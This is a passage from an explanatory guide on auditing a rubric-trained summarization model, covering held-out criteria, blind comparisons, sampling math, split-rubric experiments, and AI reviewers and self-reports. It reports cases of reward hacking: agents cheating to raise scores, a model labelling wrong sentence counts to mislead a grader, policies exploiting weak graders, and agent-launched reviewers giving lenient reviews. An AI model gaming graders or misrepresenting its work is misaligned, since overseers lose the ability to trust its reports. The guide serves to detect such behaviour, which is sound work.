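The auditors should list the qualities the work needs before they read the rubric, because afterward they will tend to think of what it already contains. They can start with the decisions people will use the work to make. For example, someone deciding whether to fund a treatment needs to know how large its benefit was, what harm it did, whether the study can show cause and effect, and what the study's main weakness is. The list should also include corrections that staff already make by hand.

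Comparing several summaries of the same paper can reveal qualities that nobody listed. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from spreadsheets. One attempt adds a column of totals as formulas, and another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers. Both get the same score under a rubric that checks only the sums, although only the formulas update when someone edits the data. The paper's system looks for such differences and writes criteria for them. On 27 tasks where attempts by three models led it to revise a rubric, the revised rubrics covered 48.6% of the fixes the benchmark required, up from 38.5%. Some revisions were harmful, such as one that accepted a mistake all three models had made. The charity should therefore include a few summaries written by people, in case every model leaves out the same thing.

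The auditors then mark how the reward treats each quality:

| Quality | How the reward treats it |
|---|---|
| Size of the main result | Scored |
| Harms | Scored together with benefits, so the grader may pass a summary that gives only benefits |
| Main weakness of the study | Unscored |
| No unsupported claims of cause and effect | Unscored |
| Numbers that match the paper | Unscored, because the grader never receives the paper |
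| Short enough to read in two minutes | Unscored, while several criteria reward added text |

A criterion may be in the rubric but have little effect on the reward. The auditors can test this by deleting the sentence about harms from some summaries and grading them again. If the reward barely changes, they should treat harms as unscored. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a similar test on clinical answers.

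### Writing held-out criteria

People who have not seen the rubric should write the criteria for everything the reward leaves out. A clinician and a statistician could do this from the papers alone, before they read any summaries. Each criterion, such as "names the weakness that most limits the conclusion", needs a yes-or-no answer that another reader could reproduce. Some criteria should also specify where the information must appear. If the weakness has to come before the recommendation, a summary that mentions it only in the last line fails.

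Standard benchmarks are a poor substitute for auditing the ungraded work directly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training the medical, science, writing and dialogue policies raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6, yet the medical policy's score on the held-out physician criteria fell by more than half.

### Comparing the models blind

The base model and the trained model now summarize the same papers, none of which appeared in training. Reviewers get the two summaries unlabeled and in random order. They choose the more useful one before applying the held-out criteria, so the criteria don't shape their first impression. The order can affect the verdict, so AI reviewers should judge each pair in both orders, as those used by Mahmoud and colleagues did. Blinding is never perfect, since a reviewer may soon recognize the longer summaries with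 more headings.

Suppose the reviewers check 200 papers for the main weakness:

| | Trained model names it | Trained model omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model names it | 130 | 30 |
| Base model omits it | 10 | 30 |

The rate fell from 80% to 70%. Only the 40 papers on which the models differ show the direction of change, and the base model did better on 30 of them. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen in about 2 of every 1,000 audits. Testing 20 criteria at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about one false alarm, so the charity should confirm a surprising decline on new papers.

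The AI reviewer should come from a different model family than the training grader. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a grader from the same family as the training grader was more lenient than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Of the physician criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as failed, the related grader passed about a quarter before training and nearly half after. This increase hid part of the decline in the trained model's answers. Equal leniency before and after training would largely have cancelled out in the comparison.

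### Controlling for length

A longer summary can win because it contains more, or lose because it takes longer to read. The auditors can separate these effects by checking the full summary, then only its first 150 words, and then a new summary written to a 150-word limit. Here are invented results for the share of summaries that name the study's main weakness:

| | Full summary | First 150 words | New 150-word summary |
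|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Trained model, crowding out | 80% | 25% | 75% |
| Trained model, omission | 40% | 20% | 35% |

A length limit fixes the problem in the crowding-out case but not in the omission case. Asking a model to be brief can itself change what it includes, so the comparison of ordinary summaries remains the main result.

Adjusting the results statistically for length removes part of the harm the audit was meant to measure if training made the summaries so long that staff miss the warnings. The charity should therefore report the results with and without the adjustment. People should also check some of the summaries for padding themselves. When Ryu and colleagues tested possible training graders, the graders agreed with stronger models only moderately about which sentences were necessary, but more closely about which were factually correct.

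### How many summaries to inspect

Criteria can't catch a fault that nobody anticipated, so someone should read a random sample of the summaries alongside the papers and trace every number to its source. The sample must be random because summaries picked for low rubric scores would mostly show faults that the rubric already catches.

If a share $p$ of all summaries has some fault, the chance that $n$ random summaries contain no example is $(1-p)^n$. To have at least a 95% chance of including one, the sample needs

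$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This gives 59 summaries if the fault affects 5% of them and 149 if it affects 2%. A clean sample of 59 is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 5%, but a sample of that size has a 55% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of summaries.

Knowing where a fault is likely to occur can save a lot of reading. Suppose a tenth of the papers are nutrition studies, and the fault affects 20% of their summaries and no others. The overall rate is then 2%, so an auditor would have to read 149 randomly chosen summaries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one with the fault, but only 14 if they were all summaries of nutrition studies.

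These figures assume that reviewers notice every fault they come across. If a reviewer catches only a share $s$ of them, $p$ in the formula becomes $sp$:

| Share of faults the reviewer catches | Summaries needed, 5% affected | Summaries needed, 2% affected |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 149 |
| 70% | 85 | 213 |
| 50% | 119 | 299 |
| 30% | 199 | 498 |

Two reviewers who each catch 70% of faults independently would together catch 91%, so they would need to check 65 summaries instead of 85. Two copies of the same model probably miss many of the same faults, so the second copy adds less.

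In the same test, GPT-5.4-mini raised false alarms on about 5% of answers that still had the required content. With similar error rates, a review of 197 summaries, 10 of them faulty, would produce about three correct flags and nine false ones, so someone has to check every flag before counting it as a real fault.

Finding a fault also doesn't show that training made it more common. The charity would need nearly 600 summaries from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%.

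### Splitting the rubric to find the cause

Comparing the trained model with the base model can show that a quality declined, but not whether the missing reward caused the decline. In a cleaner experiment, researchers randomly split a large pool of criteria, including the main weakness and the other qualities on the auditors' list, into halves A and B. They train one copy of the base model on half A and another on half B, using the same papers, grader and number of steps. An independent grader then applies all the criteria to both copies and the base model, so that each criterion is tested on one copy that was rewarded for it and one that was not.

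The results might look like this, as shares of summaries that meet each criterion:

| Criterion | Base model | When scored | When unscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the main weakness | 60% | 85% | 45% |
| Gives the number of participants | 70% | 95% | 78% |
| Avoids unsupported causal claims | 75% | 82% | 75% |

The first criterion shows selective effort, because its score fell by 15 points when it earned no credit. The second shows spillover, and the third didn't change when unscored. Without the base model's scores for comparison, the 17-point difference between the trained copies on the number of participants could look like neglect, although both copies improved.

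The random split matters because rubric writers tend to choose qualities that are easy to describe and check. If they decided which half earned credit, the scored and unscored criteria would differ in kind. A general criterion also has to stay in the same half for every paper, because a model rewarded for naming the main weakness in half of the papers would probably learn to name it in all of them. Criteria with similar wording should stay together for the same reason, as they do in the block version of *Rubric Dropout*. The researchers should repeat the experiment with several splits and training runs, since a single split might put most of the criteria that encourage long answers in the same half.

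No published study appears to have done exactly this, though several have trained on part of a reward and tested the rest. Pyatkin and colleagues left out one category of checkable constraint at a time and measured accuracy on IFEval, an older test of such constraints. Leaving out the constraints on letter case or format barely mattered, and accuracy still rose from 81% before training to about 90%. Leaving out length or keyword constraints did the most harm. Those two categories had also gained the most in their final model, by 21 and 16 points, compared with 9 for case and 5 for format. Practice on other constraints evidently didn't replace practice on these. But for this comparison they reported only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether an omitted category fell below its starting level.

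Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy on only the essential criteria of each rubric and another on everything except the pitfall criteria. The first scored 34.9% on HealthBench and the second 37.2%. These are also overall scores, and the essential criteria were not a random half of each rubric. In *Autorubric*, a policy trained on expert-written criteria did at least as well as it had before training on eight of nine types of instruction in IFEval, with gains of at most 4.5 points. That counts against widespread neglect of ungraded work, but some of those instructions may resemble the training criteria.

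In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) compared training on checkable constraints alone with training on document-writing tasks whose reward also covers the content of each section. Training on the constraints alone often led to reward hacking and hurt performance on a separate benchmark of complex instructions, while training with scored content did not hurt performance on that benchmark. The two training sets differ in their tasks as well as their rewards, so scoring the content may not explain the whole difference. *Rubric Dropout* doesn't isolate the effect of scoring either, because it chooses new criteria at every step, so no criterion goes unscored throughout training.

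### A check from the model's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check that needs no grader, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell^{\text{without}}(o_{ij})-\ell^{\text{with}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

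Here $N$ is 300, $K$ is 10, $o_{ij}$ is the $j$th answer to question $i$, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. If training moves them to −0.6 and −0.5, the gap shrinks to −0.1, because the policy now tends to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

In each of the four main runs, the gap closely tracked the rubric score from the panel of stronger graders, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak training grader, the gap stopped closing around the time the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising. A developer could use this as a signal to stop training. In tests with three model sizes, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% of the panel's peak score, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward, so the practical benefit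 was small even where the signal worked very well.

Longer answers don't seem to explain the result. Answers grew most with the weak grader, where the gap stopped closing. The answers the policy wrote with the rubric in its prompt also stayed good throughout, so a decline in those answers doesn't explain why the gap was closing.

The gap can't reveal a quality that is missing from the rubric. Both probabilities come from the same policy, and the rubric is the only difference between the prompts. If the charity's model stops naming weaknesses in both settings, the gap won't show the loss. The gap closely followed the panel's scores, but the panel was also using that rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, yet graders who judged without the rubric preferred the base model.

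An auditor could put held-out criteria in the prompt instead of the training rubric. The gap might then widen as the policy moved away from the held-out criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this, and someone would still have to write the criteria.

### How far to trust AI reviewers

Few organizations can pay people to read thousands of summaries, so AIs will do much of the reviewing. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research about large agent projects, reports that AI reviewers gave him a reasonable picture of straightforward work when he told them to be critical and ignore existing descriptions. On harder tasks, they sometimes read the working agent's write-up and concluded that the agent had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.

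Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when nobody had told them to look for it. In one project, several agents worked separately to raise a score, and Greenblatt had another model combine their approaches. One approach got its high score by blatant cheating, but the model's description of the approaches didn't make this clear, and he wasted time on the combined version. When he asked about cheating, the model identified it immediately.

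He also found that reviewers' ratings could be poorly related to real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. A charity that picked the summary with the highest AI rating might therefore select for persuasive writing. When agents launched their own reviewers, the agents' instructions sometimes led to lenient reviews.

These are one person's observations of older models, but they suggest some simple precautions. A person should write the reviewer's instructions, and the reviewer should get the original paper and the summary without the model's account of its own work. Specific questions help, such as whether each number matches the paper. A general request to look for problems can mislead. A model once repeatedly asked Greenblatt where the issue was when there wasn't one.

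The charity can estimate how often its reviewer catches faults by planting some. It could take 50 good summaries, change a number or delete the mention of the main weakness in each, and mix them in with the rest. If the reviewer flags 35, its estimated catch rate is 70%, which goes into the sampling formula as $s$. With only 50 planted faults, the true rate could plausibly be between 57% and 83%. Natural faults may also be harder to notice than planted ones, so the larger sample sizes are safer.

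### Asking the model what it left out

Models often admit to unfinished work when someone asks directly, as Greenblatt's agents usually did. But he almost never saw one volunteer that it might have done a poor job, so an auditor who wants a useful self-report has to ask for it.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report honestly on its own work. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report that lists the stated and implied requirements, judges whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A reward model scores the report only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer, so admitting a shortcut does not reduce the model's reward.

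In one test, a user asked for a letter with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" even where the counts were wrong, which might have fooled a careless grader. It wrote in its report that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to report it in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. An auditor needs to know what share of violations went unreported, which would be 22% if the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases.

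In the most encouraging experiment, a weak grader scored both the answers and the reports during training. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, which became less accurate when judged by a stronger grader. Over the same period, its reports became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. OpenAI suggests this is because an honest account backed by evidence is easier to write than a consistent false one. The experiments used relatively little computation and data, so it is uncertain whether the result would hold in longer training.

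Nearly all the missed failures came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model failed to detect its own mistake. For the charity, a self-report could therefore expose a section of the paper that the model skipped, but probably not a table that it misread. The model may also fail to list "name the main weakness" as an implied requirement, so the auditors can supply their own list of qualities.

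### Choosing a combination

The methods differ most in what somebody has to know beforehand:

| Method | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out criteria | Declines in particular qualities | Faults nobody wrote a criterion for |
| Blind comparison | An overall decline, whatever its source | Rare faults, and errors that look convincing |
| Close reading of a random sample | Unexpected faults and factual errors | Faults too rare for the sample |
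| Split-rubric experiment | Whether rewarding some criteria lowers others | Qualities outside the pool of criteria |
| Self-internalization gap | When a policy stops improving on its rubric | Everything the rubric omits |
| AI reviewers | Specified faults in large numbers of summaries | Unspecified faults, and work with a persuasive write-up |
| Self-reports | Shortcuts the model recognizes | Mistakes the model doesn't notice |

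With a small budget, the charity should prioritize a blind comparison and a close reading by people. Together, these can show that staff prefer the old summaries and suggest why, even if the auditors' list was incomplete. The split-rubric experiment requires at least two extra training runs, so it makes more sense for a developer that plans to train many models the same way.

### When an audit criterion enters the reward

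If the audit shows that the trained model names the main weakness less often, the obvious fix is to add that criterion to the rubric. This may well work, but it makes the criterion much weaker evidence in the next audit. A summary usually met the ungraded criterion because the model had found a weakness in the paper, but once the criterion is graded, training reinforces any wording that passes. The model might add "the sample was small" to every summary, even for a trial with 40,000 participants. The pass rate could rise to 90% while staff learn little more about the papers. The charity would need a new check, such as having a statistician decide whether each summary names the weakness that matters.

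Ryu and colleagues faced the same trade-off. After they added factual correctness and necessity to the reward, their rubric-free comparison was no longer independent of it, because the graders' instructions also emphasized correctness and conciseness. They sensibly repeated the comparison with other instructions, and graders still preferred the trained model.

Audit results can influence training without entering the reward if they are used to choose a checkpoint. If a developer has 20 equally good checkpoints, and chance variation gives their audit scores a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points above the average. *Autorubric* reports a rise in average rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795 on the same prompts that the researchers used to choose the checkpoint, so some of that gain may be due to chance. The charity should therefore set aside some papers and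 criteria that nobody uses until it has chosen the final model, and replace them before the next round of training.
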